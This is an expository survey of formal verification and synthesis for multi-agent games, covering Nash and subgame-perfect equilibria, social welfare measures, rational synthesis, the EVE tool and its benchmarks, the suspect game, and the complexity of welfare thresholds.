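# Verifying strategies and equilibria for several autonomous agents, and specifying social welfare in their synthesis

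## Games between agents, equilibria and social welfare

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to check whether a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system should do. Synthesis constructs a system that meets a given specification. Both fields began with single programs. Warehouse robots, self-driving cars and devices on a shared radio channel raise a different problem, because each is an agent with its own objective and nobody controls them all. A designer can suggest a strategy to each agent, but an agent will presumably ignore the suggestion if it can do better with another strategy.

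Game theory explains which suggested strategies agents will follow. Its central notion is the equilibrium, a collection of strategies, one per agent, such that no agent gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome for every agent. A designer who cares about the group may therefore also try to include in the specification a requirement on social welfare, a number that summarises how well the agents do together.

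### Hostile environments and agents with aims

*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) describes the usual abstraction for classical synthesis as a two-player zero-sum game between a system and its environment, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The task is to find a strategy for the system that guarantees the specification whatever the environment does. Such a strategy is valuable when it exists because it requires no assumptions about anyone's motives, and it is the right kind to look for when defending against an attacker on a computer network.

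Often an agent has no strategy that guarantees its goal against every possible behaviour of the others. The reason is rather artificial, because the guarantee must cover even behaviour that would not serve the others' own goals. *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) gives the example of a file-sharing network with two agents. Each wants to download infinitely often and has no incentive to upload, but one agent can download only while the other uploads. Agent 0 cannot guarantee its downloads, because agent 1 might never upload. But agent 0 can announce a tit-for-tat strategy, in which it uploads in the first step and then copies agent 1's previous action. Agent 1 can then keep downloading only if it keeps uploading, which lets agent 0 keep downloading too.

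*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the assumption about agents' goals matters in a network where users send packets over a shared channel and simultaneous transmissions collide. If the model treats one group of users as opponents of the rest, the opponents' best plan is to cause collisions on purpose. If each user instead wants its own packets to arrive quickly, everyone has a reason to avoid collisions.

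Under the milder assumption, any guarantee depends on the designer having the agents' objectives right and does not cover a faulty or malicious agent. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) partly defends the assumption on the grounds that a detailed model of how a human or a sophisticated robot behaves may be out of reach, while their overarching goals are often easier to identify.

### The game model

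The most general model needed here is the concurrent stochastic game. Parker (2023) notes in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* that other authors call it a Markov game. It has a finite set of agents, a finite set of states with one initial state, and a finite set of actions available to each agent in each state. At every step, all agents choose an action at the same time, without seeing one another's current choice. A transition function maps the current state and the agents' joint action to a probability distribution over next states.

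In a model of two robots on a warehouse floor, the state records both positions, and each robot can move north, south, east or west. If the wheels slip one time in ten, the action "east" moves a robot one square with probability 0.9 and leaves it in place with probability 0.1. Two robots have 16 joint actions and three have 64. This growth limits how large a model anyone can check.

A strategy maps the history of the game to an agent's next action, or to a probability distribution over actions if the agent randomises. A strategy profile contains one strategy for each agent. A run is the whole sequence of states and joint actions, and the profile and the transition probabilities together determine how likely each run is.

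An objective is what an agent wants from the run. It can be a reward to maximise, such as the number of packets delivered, or a condition in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for properties of a run over time. LTL adds two basic operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not": X, for "at the next step", and U, for "until". Two more follow from them. F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ ("always φ") abbreviates "not F not φ". Some examples from traffic:

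- F parked: at some point in the run the car is parked.
- G ¬crash: the car never crashes.
- G F green: whatever the moment, the light is green then or later, so it never stays red for good.
- (¬enter) U green: the car stays out of the junction until the light is green, and the light does turn green.

The agents' objectives and the designer's specification can be different formulas. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two robots start in corners of a grid and each has the goal of eventually reaching the opposite corner. The designer also wants the robots never to crash into each other, which is not part of either robot's goal.

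A formula is either true or false of a run, but chance can make many runs possible. The payoff of agent i under a profile σ is therefore the probability that the run satisfies its objective φᵢ:

uᵢ(σ) = Pr(run satisfies φᵢ).

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022) score their agents this way in *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*. If the objective is a reward, the payoff is the expected reward. In a game without randomness, a profile produces a single run, so a temporal-logic payoff is either 1 or 0.

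### Nash equilibrium and the stag hunt

Write (σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ′) for the profile in which agent i switches to another strategy σᵢ′ and everyone else keeps to σ. The profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative σᵢ′,

uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ′).

It is an ε-Nash equilibrium if the inequality holds once ε is subtracted from the right-hand side. With probabilities as payoffs, ε = 0.05 means that no agent can raise its chance of success by more than five percentage points by deviating. The tolerance is partly a concession to numerical methods, which approximate payoffs. There is a theoretical reason too: Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that for objectives over an unlimited horizon the existence of an exact equilibrium in these stochastic games is an open problem, whereas an ε-Nash equilibrium exists for every positive ε for the objectives they consider. (Agents that share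 a signal, such as a traffic light, can also reach a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by disobeying the signal.)

The definition considers only one agent deviating at a time, and the stag hunt illustrates this limit. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes the story from Rousseau. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. A hunter can catch a hare alone, and it is worth 3. Catching a stag takes both hunters and gives each of them 4, while a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Each cell below lists hunter A's payoff, then hunter B's.

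| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, with a total payoff of 8 for stag and 6 for hare. Outcomes where the hunters choose different animals are not equilibria, since the lone stag hunter gains 3 by switching. In the only other equilibrium, each hunter hunts stag with probability 3/4. Stag and hare then both yield 3 on average, so the expected total is again 6.

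A procedure that returns the first equilibrium it finds may therefore return the worse one and still be correct. The designer also cannot count on the hunters to find the better one by themselves. Skyrms observes that a cautious hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare will hunt hare, for an expected payoff of 3 rather than 2. Hunting stag takes some trust, which a recommendation known to both agents can supply. In a comparison that Fisman and colleagues draw, a published technical standard does the same, because a programmer who implements it assumes that other programs implement it too.

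### Measuring social welfare

The total of 8 or 6 is the utilitarian measure of welfare, the sum of the agents' payoffs. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) studies both this measure and the egalitarian one, the payoff of the worst-off agent. Jothimurugan and colleagues use the average, which ranks outcomes the same way as the sum when the number of agents is fixed.

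In the stag hunt, stag is better by both the sum and the minimum of the payoffs, but the two measures can easily rank outcomes differently. Payoffs of (9, 1) have a higher sum than (4, 4), 10 against 8, but a lower minimum, 1 against 4. The difference is greater when payoffs can only be 1 or 0, because the sum is then the number of agents whose objectives hold, while the minimum is 0 whether nine agents out of ten are satisfied or none. Using the sum also assumes that different agents' payoffs are comparable. Probabilities put all payoffs on the same scale from 0 to 1, but adding them is a decision to treat every agent's objective as equally important.

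Pareto optimality avoids that decision, which makes it a weaker criterion. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes some agent better off without making another worse off. Hunting hare together is not Pareto optimal, because both hunters would prefer the stag. But (9, 1) and (4, 4) can both be Pareto optimal, and the criterion does not rank one above the other. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives a practical example, a stand-off between two cars travelling in opposite directions. The game has two Nash equilibria, both Pareto optimal, and neither car can tell which one to play. The paper proposes resolving this through communication between the drivers or a convention shared by all self-driving cars.

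### Some equilibrium, every equilibrium, the best equilibrium

The requirement that the agents should reach a good equilibrium can mean several things. Suppose the designer of the stag hunt wants total welfare of at least 7.

At least one equilibrium meets the target, since hunting stag together gives 8. In the temporal-logic setting, researchers call this kind of question E-Nash. It is the question of whether at least one Nash equilibrium of a given game produces a run that satisfies a given formula. A positive answer is useful to a designer who can recommend a profile and expect the agents to follow it.

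Not every equilibrium meets the target, because hunting hare together gives 6. If the agents choose for themselves, the stronger property to check is that every equilibrium meets the target. For a temporal-logic property φ, this means searching for a counterexample, because every equilibrium satisfies φ exactly when no equilibrium satisfies "not φ". However, a game with no equilibrium passes trivially. Brice, who studies games that may have no equilibrium, proposes testing the property against behaviour that is "as rational as possible" instead, using the ε-version of the equilibrium.

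Finding the best equilibrium is an optimisation problem, and here the best equilibrium gives a welfare of 8. The worst gives 6, so 6 is the highest welfare guaranteed in every equilibrium. Gutierrez and colleagues show in their work on complexity that the optimum can be approximated by repeatedly asking whether some equilibrium reaches a given threshold. If some equilibrium reaches 7 and none reaches 9, the best value is at least 7 and below 9, and each further question halves that interval.

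The same split appears when the designer controls one agent, the system, and cares about that agent's payoff. *Non-cooperative rational synthesis problem for probabilistic strategies* (2024) distinguishes a cooperative problem from a non-cooperative one. The cooperative problem is to decide whether some Nash equilibrium gives the system a payoff of at least μ. In the non-cooperative problem, the system fixes its strategy first and must then receive at least μ in every equilibrium among the remaining agents, given that strategy.

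Each of these questions has a verification form and a synthesis form. Rational verification decides whether a property of a system holds in some, or in every, equilibrium. Rational synthesis must also produce strategies that form an equilibrium and meet the specification. A narrower verification task is to check whether any agent could gain by deviating from a given strategy profile, such as one produced by a learning algorithm.

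### How punishment sustains an equilibrium

The best outcome is an equilibrium in the stag hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs that Skyrms uses, two agents who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 2 each, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so a single round ends with a total of 4, although mutual cooperation would give 6.

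Repeating the game can make cooperation an equilibrium. If the game continues after each round with probability 0.6, it lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Each agent chooses between always defecting and a trigger strategy, which cooperates until the other agent defects and then defects for good. Two trigger agents expect 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 each. A defector who meets a trigger agent gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each of the 1.5 further rounds expected, for a total of 7. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, sustained by the threat of retaliation. If the chance of another round falls below one half, the threat is too weak to deter defection. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 5 for each agent, so the repeated dilemma is now a stag hunt.

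Several verification methods generalise the trigger strategy. The agents agree on a run, and each follows it while monitoring the others. If agent j deviates, all the others switch to a punishment strategy that holds j's payoff as low as they can. To check whether this threat is enough to deter j, an algorithm solves a zero-sum game between j, who maximises its payoff, and a coalition of all the other agents, who minimise it. The coalition plays the role of the hostile environment in classical synthesis, and the algorithm solves one such game for each potential deviator. If no agent can beat its agreed payoff by deviating at any point along the run, the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The argument assumes that the others can see a deviation and identify who made it.

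Nash equilibrium also assumes that the other agents would carry out the punishment, even at a cost to themselves. Fisman and colleagues illustrate this problem with the Ultimatum game, in which one agent proposes to keep a share x of a unit sum. If the other agent accepts, it gets 1 − x; if it rejects, both get nothing. A profile in which the proposer demands everything and the responder rejects every offer is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can improve alone. But a responder who received an offer above zero would lose by rejecting it, so the threat is not credible.

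Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those that arise only because someone deviated. It still allows the trigger strategy's threat, since mutual defection is itself an equilibrium. How much the stricter requirement matters in practice depends on the agents. A robot with fixed software will carry out a punishment that lowers its own payoff if its program contains one, but an owner who can update the software after a deviation has good reason to remove the punishment.

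## Checking temporal properties at equilibrium: rational synthesis and the EVE tool

The punishment method is easiest to turn into a complete algorithm when the game has no randomness and every objective is an LTL formula. Each agent then either succeeds or fails, and only an agent that fails has a reason to deviate. Rational synthesis began in this setting, and EVE, a tool that automatically checks properties of equilibria, also uses it.

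### Rational synthesis

Fisman and colleagues treat the system under design as agent 0 and the agents in its environment as agents 1 to n. Each agent controls some Boolean variables and sets them to true or false at every step. The input is one LTL formula per agent, φ₀ to φₙ. The output is a strategy profile (π₀, …, πₙ) that meets two conditions:

- The run that results when everyone follows the profile satisfies φ₀.
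- Once the system commits to π₀, the strategies π₁ to πₙ form an equilibrium among the other agents.

The equilibrium can be a Nash equilibrium, a subgame-perfect equilibrium or a profile of dominant strategies. A strategy is dominant if it serves its agent at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other agents do. The system's commitment matters mainly for subgame-perfect equilibria, where it makes the system's own threats credible.

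Fisman and colleagues represent a strategy profile as an infinite tree. Its branches are the possible histories, and the label at each node gives every agent's next action. They then construct an automaton that accepts exactly the trees that meet both conditions. If the automaton accepts a tree, that tree contains the strategies.

This form of the problem is cooperative, because the designer chooses the other agents' equilibrium as well as the system's strategy. In the file-sharing network, suppose agent 0 always uploads and the profile recommends that agent 1 do the same. Both succeed and agent 1 has nothing to gain by deviating, so this is a solution. But agent 1 also succeeds if it never uploads. That response is an equilibrium too, and in it agent 0 never completes a download. *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) makes the general point that the cooperative guarantee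 lasts only as long as the agents keep to the chosen equilibrium.

The non-cooperative problem is to find a system strategy π₀ such that φ₀ holds in every equilibrium response. Tit-for-tat is one such strategy, because agent 1 can always succeed against it, and therefore does in every equilibrium, but only if agent 0 succeeds too. Whether a strategy solves the problem also depends on which responses count as rational. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* (2024) admits only subgame-perfect ones.

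### How EVE finds an equilibrium

Gutierrez and colleagues built EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment, to check whether a game has a Nash equilibrium, whether a given LTL formula holds in some equilibrium (E-Nash), and whether the formula holds in every equilibrium (A-Nash). The agents act simultaneously, do not randomise, and can see everything that has happened, including one another's past actions.

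Two robots, A and B, each need to get through a corridor with room for only one. At the start, each robot either enters or waits. If both wait, nothing changes. If both enter, they jam permanently. If only one enters, it gets through, and from then on it can open the far door for the other robot or keep it shut. The game has five states: start, jammed, only A through, only B through, and both through. A's objective is F a, where a means A is through, and B's is F b.

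The user describes each agent to EVE as a reactive module, which lists the Boolean variables the agent controls and its guarded commands. A guarded command pairs a condition with an assignment, and the agent may make the assignment whenever the condition holds. Robot A's module would contain two commands that apply at the start, one for entering and one for waiting, and the robot's strategy would determine which one it executes.

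EVE then converts the LTL objectives into parity objectives. In a parity game, every state has a whole number, its priority, and an agent succeeds if the smallest priority that the run visits infinitely often is even. For "the light is green infinitely often", for instance, green states get priority 0 and the others get 1. Many formulas need memory of the past, so EVE builds an automaton for each objective that reads the run and records the relevant history. A state of the new game consists of a state of the old game and the current state of every automaton. The agents' actions and the equilibria stay the same. In the corridor, the state already records who is through, so the objectives need no extra memory. A's priority is 0 in the states where A is through and 1 in the other three.

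A parity objective depends only on what happens infinitely often, so whether the others can still make an agent fail depends only on the current state of the new game. For each agent, EVE computes the punishment region, the set of states from which the others can force that agent to fail. To do this, it solves the zero-sum parity game between the agent and the coalition of the others. At each step the coalition moves first and the agent replies, because the punishment has to work against every reply.

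The coalition against robot A is just B. A's punishment region contains the jam, where A has failed, and the state where only B is through, because B can then shut A out. It also contains the start, because if B enters, A can only enter too and cause a jam, or wait and find the door shut. B's region likewise contains the start, the jam and the state where only A is through.

Finally, EVE goes through the possible sets of successful agents. Agents in the set need no deterrent. For each agent outside it, EVE deletes every state outside that agent's punishment region and every combination of moves by the others that would let the agent leave the region. It then searches what remains for a run on which everyone in the set succeeds. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium exactly when EVE finds such a run for at least one set. The resulting strategies follow the run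 and punish any agent outside the set that deviates.

| Robots that succeed | States the run may use | Run that EVE can find |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | all five | A enters first, then opens the door |
| A only | start, jammed, only A through | A enters first and keeps the door shut |
| B only | start, jammed, only B through | B enters first and keeps the door shut |
| neither | start, jammed | both enter and jam |

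In the last row, both robots fail, yet neither can improve. If A waited instead, B would get through and then keep the door shut. B loses nothing by this, so even subgame perfection does not rule out the jam.

### What the answer says about welfare

If social welfare is the number of robots that get through, the corridor has equilibria with welfare 2, 1 and 0. The existence check stops at the first set of agents for which it finds a run, so it could return the jam, depending on the order in which it tries the sets.

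To exclude the jam, the designer has to put the desired outcome into the formula. For E-Nash, EVE adds an automaton for the formula to the final search. With F a ∧ F b, the answer to E-Nash is yes, and EVE can supply the strategies. The answer to A-Nash for the same formula is no, and EVE returns a counterexample, such as the jam or a run in which one robot blocks the other.

A formula can thus require that particular agents succeed. It can also express a property that is not any agent's own goal, such as that the two robots on a grid never collide. Gutierrez and colleagues show a layout in which no equilibrium gets both robots to their corners safely. The robots must move at every step, and one of them has no spare squares where it can go back and forth while the other passes.

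However, E-Nash gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it does not rank the equilibria that satisfy a formula. For example, F a holds both in the equilibrium where both robots get through and in the one where A keeps B from getting through. A designer who wants as many agents as possible to succeed has to check one set of agents after another, or use a specification that counts satisfied agents.

*Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (2019) instead gives formulas degrees of satisfaction. Its weak form of rational synthesis returns the highest value the system's formula can take when the environment's agents are in equilibrium. Its strong form returns the highest value the system can guarantee whichever equilibrium those agents play. If the formula measures welfare, these values are the optimistic and pessimistic welfare optima.

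### The cost of temporal-logic objectives

E-Nash with LTL objectives is 2EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can solve it in time 2^(2^p(n)), where n is the input size and p is a polynomial, but no algorithm can solve it in single-exponential time in the worst case. Ordinary LTL model checking, which checks whether every run of a system satisfies a formula, is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only polynomial memory and at most exponential time.

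The difference comes from hostile synthesis, which rational synthesis contains as a special case. Give the system the formula φ₀ and a single opponent the formula ¬φ₀. In any solution, the run satisfies φ₀ and the opponent cannot make φ₀ false by changing its strategy. The system's strategy therefore guarantees φ₀ against everything the opponent could do, and finding such a strategy is already 2EXPTIME-complete. (Fisman and colleagues' own proof gives the opponent the objective "true". That works for the non-cooperative problem, where every response of such an agent is an equilibrium. In the cooperative problem, the designer could simply assign it a helpful strategy.)

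The conversion to parity games accounts for most of EVE's computation. In the worst case, the automaton for a formula of length n has on the order of 2^(2^n) states, which is about 4 billion for n = 5, but many formulas have small automata. The running time is polynomial in the number of states of the original model, exponential in the number of agents and doubly exponential in the length of their objectives.

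Simpler objectives help a great deal. In their later work on complexity, Gutierrez and colleagues restrict objectives to a fragment of LTL called GR(1), whose formulas have the form

(GF ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF ψₘ) → (GF χ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF χₙ),

where each ψ and χ describes a single state. In words, if certain things keep happening, then certain other things keep happening too. The corridor objectives fit this form, because a robot that is through stays through, so F a is equivalent to GF a. With GR(1) objectives and an LTL property to check, E-Nash is PSPACE-complete, like model checking. If the property is in GR(1) as well, the problem takes polynomial time for any fixed number of agents. E-Nash with an LTL property is also PSPACE-complete if each agent maximises a mean payoff, its average reward over an infinite run.

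Even with such restrictions on formulas, agents still need to observe the game fully. If they have only partial information, the problem is undecidable in general.

### EVE's benchmarks in 2020 and its later use

In 2020, Gutierrez and colleagues compared EVE with two other tools, PRALINE and MCMAS. PRALINE computes Nash equilibria in concurrent games. MCMAS checks multi-agent systems against formulas in a logic that can express that an equilibrium exists. One benchmark was a gossip protocol, in which servers hold copies of the same data. Each server either serves clients or exchanges updates with other servers, and its objective is to exchange updates infinitely often. The table gives the time in seconds to decide whether an equilibrium exists. Each run was limited to two hours on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory.

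| Agents | States | Transitions | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 761 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 2.30 | 10.1 | over limit |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 16.6 | 255 | over limit |
| 7 | 128 | 2,187 | 203 | 5,156 | over limit |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697 | over limit | over limit |

EVE scales best here, but it still took more than an hour on a model with 256 states. Checking a formula takes longer. EVE took 634 seconds to solve E-Nash with six servers and exceeded the limit with seven.

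EVE's lead is larger still on E-Nash, where PRALINE exceeded the limit with five servers, but that comparison is less fair because the other tools had to solve a larger game. PRALINE and MCMAS do not support E-Nash directly, so Gutierrez and colleagues added two agents to the game for them. If the formula φ holds, both extra agents are satisfied. If it fails, one is satisfied only when two bits match and the other only when they differ, so one of the two can always gain by deviating. The enlarged game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when some equilibrium of the original satisfies φ.

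In the grid benchmark, EVE's running time depended strongly on the formula. EVE took 1.6 seconds on average to look for a collision-free equilibrium on a 4×4 grid and 22.5 seconds on a 5×5 grid. A coordinate on the 5×5 grid needs a third bit, which makes the formula that compares the robots' positions longer and its automaton larger. On a 7×7 grid, with an average of 228 states, the check took 49 seconds.

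The tools can also disagree about whether an equilibrium exists. In one family of three-agent games, EVE found an equilibrium where PRALINE and MCMAS reported none. EVE's strategies can react to the agents' actions, while the other tools' strategies react only to the states visited. If two agents' deviations lead to the same state, the other agents can tell whom to punish only from the actions.

The University of Oxford's *Welcome to EVE Website* offers the tool online and for download. According to the code's page, *Equilibrium Verification Environment*, the tool requires version 4.07 or earlier of the OCaml programming language; version 4.07 dates from 2018. Abate, Harrenstein and colleagues surveyed the underlying problem, rational verification, in 2021. In 2024, Phetmanee, Sevegnani and Andrei presented StEVe, which extends the model checker PRISM-games rather than EVE. StEVe builds games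 between an attacker and a defender from public databases of software vulnerabilities and computes a defence strategy on the assumption that the attacker responds rationally.

### When no rational response exists

A property can hold in every equilibrium because there are no equilibria. Brice examines this problem for turn-based games in which one agent, the Leader, already has a strategy. The question is whether the Leader's payoff exceeds a threshold in every equilibrium among the other agents. Testing the strategy against every possible behaviour would be too strict. For example, if the Leader is a self-driving car and all other drivers might conspire to kill its passenger, the best strategy is to stay in the garage. To check only the equilibria, an algorithm can build the Leader's strategy into the game, so that the Leader has no choices left, and examine the equilibria of the combined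 game.

If the other agents have no equilibrium response, the Leader's strategy passes whatever the threshold. Brice calls this the "temptation of chaos". It can happen in a small game where agents 1 and 2 take turns, and each can stop the game or pass. If agent 1 stops, agent 1 gets 1 and agent 2 gets 2. If agent 2 stops, they get 0 and 1. If nobody ever stops, they get 2 and 0.

Whenever agent 2 is going to stop, agent 1 prefers to stop first, but if agent 1 is about to stop, agent 2 prefers to pass. If agent 2 always passes, agent 1 passes too, and then agent 2 should have stopped, so no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. If we add a Leader who makes no moves and always gets 0, it is vacuously true that the Leader gets more than 1 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Brice's own example leads to the same absurd conclusion.

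In the games that Brice studies, when the Leader's strategy uses finite memory, the flaw affects only subgame-perfect equilibrium with mean payoffs, because in the other cases an equilibrium response always exists. The flaw arises more easily in EVE's games, where the agents move simultaneously and cannot randomise. For example, if one agent wants two bits to match and the other wants them to differ, there is no equilibrium, and A-Nash answers yes for every formula. Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge this, and a user can detect it by first checking whether an equilibrium exists.

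Brice's remedy is to find the smallest ε for which the other agents have an ε-subgame-perfect response, one from which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating after any history. The claim about the Leader's strategy must then hold for all such responses. In the stopping game, the smallest ε is 1. If both agents always plan to stop, agent 2 can gain 1 by passing, and agent 1 can gain nothing. The Leader still gets 0, so the claim that it gets more than 1 now correctly fails. For mean payoffs, the remedy raises the complexity from coNP-complete to P^NP-complete. An algorithm finds ε by binary search, with a polynomial number of calls to an NP solver.

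Synthesis makes the problem worse, because a procedure that searches for a passing strategy may choose one precisely because it leaves the other agents without a rational response. Brice describes a Leader with unlimited memory who rewards another agent for making a certain move as late as possible, but not for never making it. Whenever the agent makes the move, waiting one more step would have been better. The example uses discounting, where later rewards count for less than earlier ones, and in such games restricting the Leader to finite memory guarantees that an equilibrium response exists. Brice leaves open whether any algorithm can solve non-cooperative rational synthesis with mean payoffs and several agents in the environment, with or without the remedy.

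## Deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies enough agents

A designer who cares only how many agents succeed can use EVE to check one set of agents after another, but with 20 agents there are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (Bhaduri, 2025) instead makes the number part of the input. Given a deterministic concurrent game, an objective for each agent and a threshold v, the problem is to decide whether the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, one in which no agent randomises, that satisfies at least v agents.

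With 20 agents, a binary search over v finds the highest welfare of any pure equilibrium in at most five such questions. If the result is too low, the designer has to accept it or change the agents' incentives.

### The suspect game

Bhaduri's method builds on the suspect game from *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (2015), by Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues. In their model, as in PRALINE, agents see only the states and not one another's actions, so they may not know who deviated. Bouyer and colleagues consider this realistic for distributed systems, where a component often detects only the effects of the others' actions.

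The suspect game has two players, Eve and Adam. Eve tries to show that a given run π is the outcome of an equilibrium, and Adam tries to refute her. A position consists of a state of the original game and a set of suspects, which at the start contains every agent. Each round has three steps:

1. Eve proposes an action for every agent.
2. Adam picks the next state. He can accept the state that Eve's proposal leads to or choose a different one.
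3. An agent remains a suspect only if it could have caused Adam's state by changing its own action while everyone else did what Eve proposed. If Adam accepted, all the suspects remain.

The set of suspects never grows, so it eventually stops changing. Eve wins if none of the final suspects does better on the run than on π. When agents either succeed or fail, this means every final suspect who fails on π also fails on the run. Eve also wins if no suspects are left, because then no single agent could have caused the run.

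For example, suppose four agents share a drone with three states: on patrol, at base A and at base B. During a patrol, either agent A or agent B can recall the drone to base A. Agent C can then keep it there or, at any later step, send it to base B, where it stays permanently. Agent D has no choices. A wants the drone to be at base A infinitely often, B wants the same for base B, and C and D want it to be on patrol infinitely often. An endless patrol therefore satisfies two agents, and every other run satisfies one.

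For v = 2, Eve has to defend the endless patrol, on which A and B fail. She proposes that nobody presses a button. Adam moves the drone to base A. Only A or B could have caused this, so they are now the suspects. Adam then accepts whatever Eve has C do. A succeeds if C keeps the drone there for good, and B succeeds if C sends it on at some point. Either way a suspect gains, so Eve loses and no equilibrium satisfies two agents. For v = 1 there is a suitable equilibrium, in which A presses the button and C keeps the drone at base A. B cannot prevent this, and C would fail at either base.

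If the agents could see who pressed, C could send the drone to base B if A pressed and keep it at base A if B pressed. Neither A nor B would then gain by pressing, so the endless patrol would be an equilibrium. In this game, a public log of button presses would raise the best equilibrium welfare from 1 to 2 without changing any agent's objective.

### Why Eve's strategy is an equilibrium

We can read a winning strategy for Eve as a strategy profile. After any sequence of states, each agent takes the action Eve would propose for it, and if nobody deviates the result is π. Suppose agent i deviates alone. At every step of the resulting run, a change in i's action explains the new state, so i remains a suspect. Eve's strategy wins whatever Adam does, so i does no better than on π.

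The converse also holds. Given an equilibrium with outcome π, Eve can propose the actions it prescribes. If agent i is still a suspect at the end, then i could have produced the whole run by deviating alone, and no agent gains by deviating alone from an equilibrium.

Both directions need deterministic games and pure strategies. If agents randomised or transitions were random, an unexpected state could occur by chance, and it would no longer make sense to ask which agent caused it.

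Bouyer and colleagues show that the size of the suspect game is polynomial in the size of the original game, even though n agents give 2ⁿ possible sets of suspects. If a deviation leaves k suspects, each of them had at least two actions to choose from, so the original game's transition table already had at least 2ᵏ entries for that state. The positions and moves are also the same for every π, and Eve's winning condition depends only on which agents fail on π.

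### The cost of a welfare threshold

The complexity of the problem depends on the type of objective. The table compares the constrained problem, which Bouyer and colleagues solve, with Bhaduri's threshold problem. In the constrained problem, the designer sets bounds on each agent's payoff, for example by naming the agents that must succeed. The threshold problem requires v agents to succeed, no matter which ones.

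P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. P^NP∥ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can send a single batch of questions to an NP solver. PSPACE, as before, contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory.

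| Objective | An agent succeeds if the run | Constrained problem | Threshold problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | visits a target state at least once | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Safety | never visits a bad state | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Büchi | visits target states infinitely often | in P | in P |
| Co-Büchi | visits bad states only finitely often | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Parity | has an even number as the smallest priority it visits infinitely often | P^NP∥-complete | NP-hard, in P^NP∥ |
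| Muller | visits infinitely often exactly the states in one of several listed sets | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Deciding whether some equilibrium meets a welfare threshold is thus about as hard as deciding whether one meets any other constraint on payoffs. For the NP-complete types, this is because an NP algorithm can guess which v agents will succeed and then solve the constrained problem for them. The one difference in the table, for parity, reflects a gap in the proofs rather than a real difference in complexity. When v = 0, the threshold problem is just to decide whether any equilibrium exists, which Bouyer and colleagues prove is already P^NP∥-hard.

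The usual way to prove NP-hardness is a reduction from SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "x or not y", which must all hold. For reachability objectives, we can build a game that goes through the variables one by one. At each variable x, one agent chooses whether the run visits the state "x true" or the state "x false". Each clause has its own agent, whose targets are the states that make the clause true. For example, the agent for "x or not y" succeeds if the run visits "x true" or "y false". The threshold v is the number of clauses.

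If a satisfying assignment exists, the run that follows it satisfies every agent. No agent then has a reason to deviate, so the run is an equilibrium and meets the threshold. Conversely, any run that satisfies every agent gives a satisfying assignment. A fast algorithm for the threshold problem would therefore also solve SAT fast. Only one agent makes choices in this game, and no punishment is involved, so the difficulty comes from satisfying many agents at once rather than from their incentives.

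The same game shows why Büchi objectives are easier. Suppose the run returns to the first variable after passing the last. It can then make x true in one round and false in the next, so it visits both states infinitely often and the two choices no longer conflict. More generally, a run that stays in a connected region can keep visiting every state in it, and under Büchi objectives visiting more states never makes an agent fail. An algorithm can therefore examine whole regions instead of every combination of choices. Under co-Büchi objectives, each additional state can make an agent fail, so choosing which states to visit is hard again.

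In all these results, the input size includes the full transition table, which for 20 agents with two actions each has more than a million entries per state. Even a polynomial-time algorithm can therefore be impractical when there are many agents. Bouyer and colleagues show that if formulas describe the transitions more compactly, the constrained problem is PSPACE-hard even for reachability, safety and Büchi objectives. Finer-grained payoffs also make the analysis harder. If each agent has several Büchi objectives and tries to satisfy as many of them as possible, even deciding whether any equilibrium exists is NP-complete.

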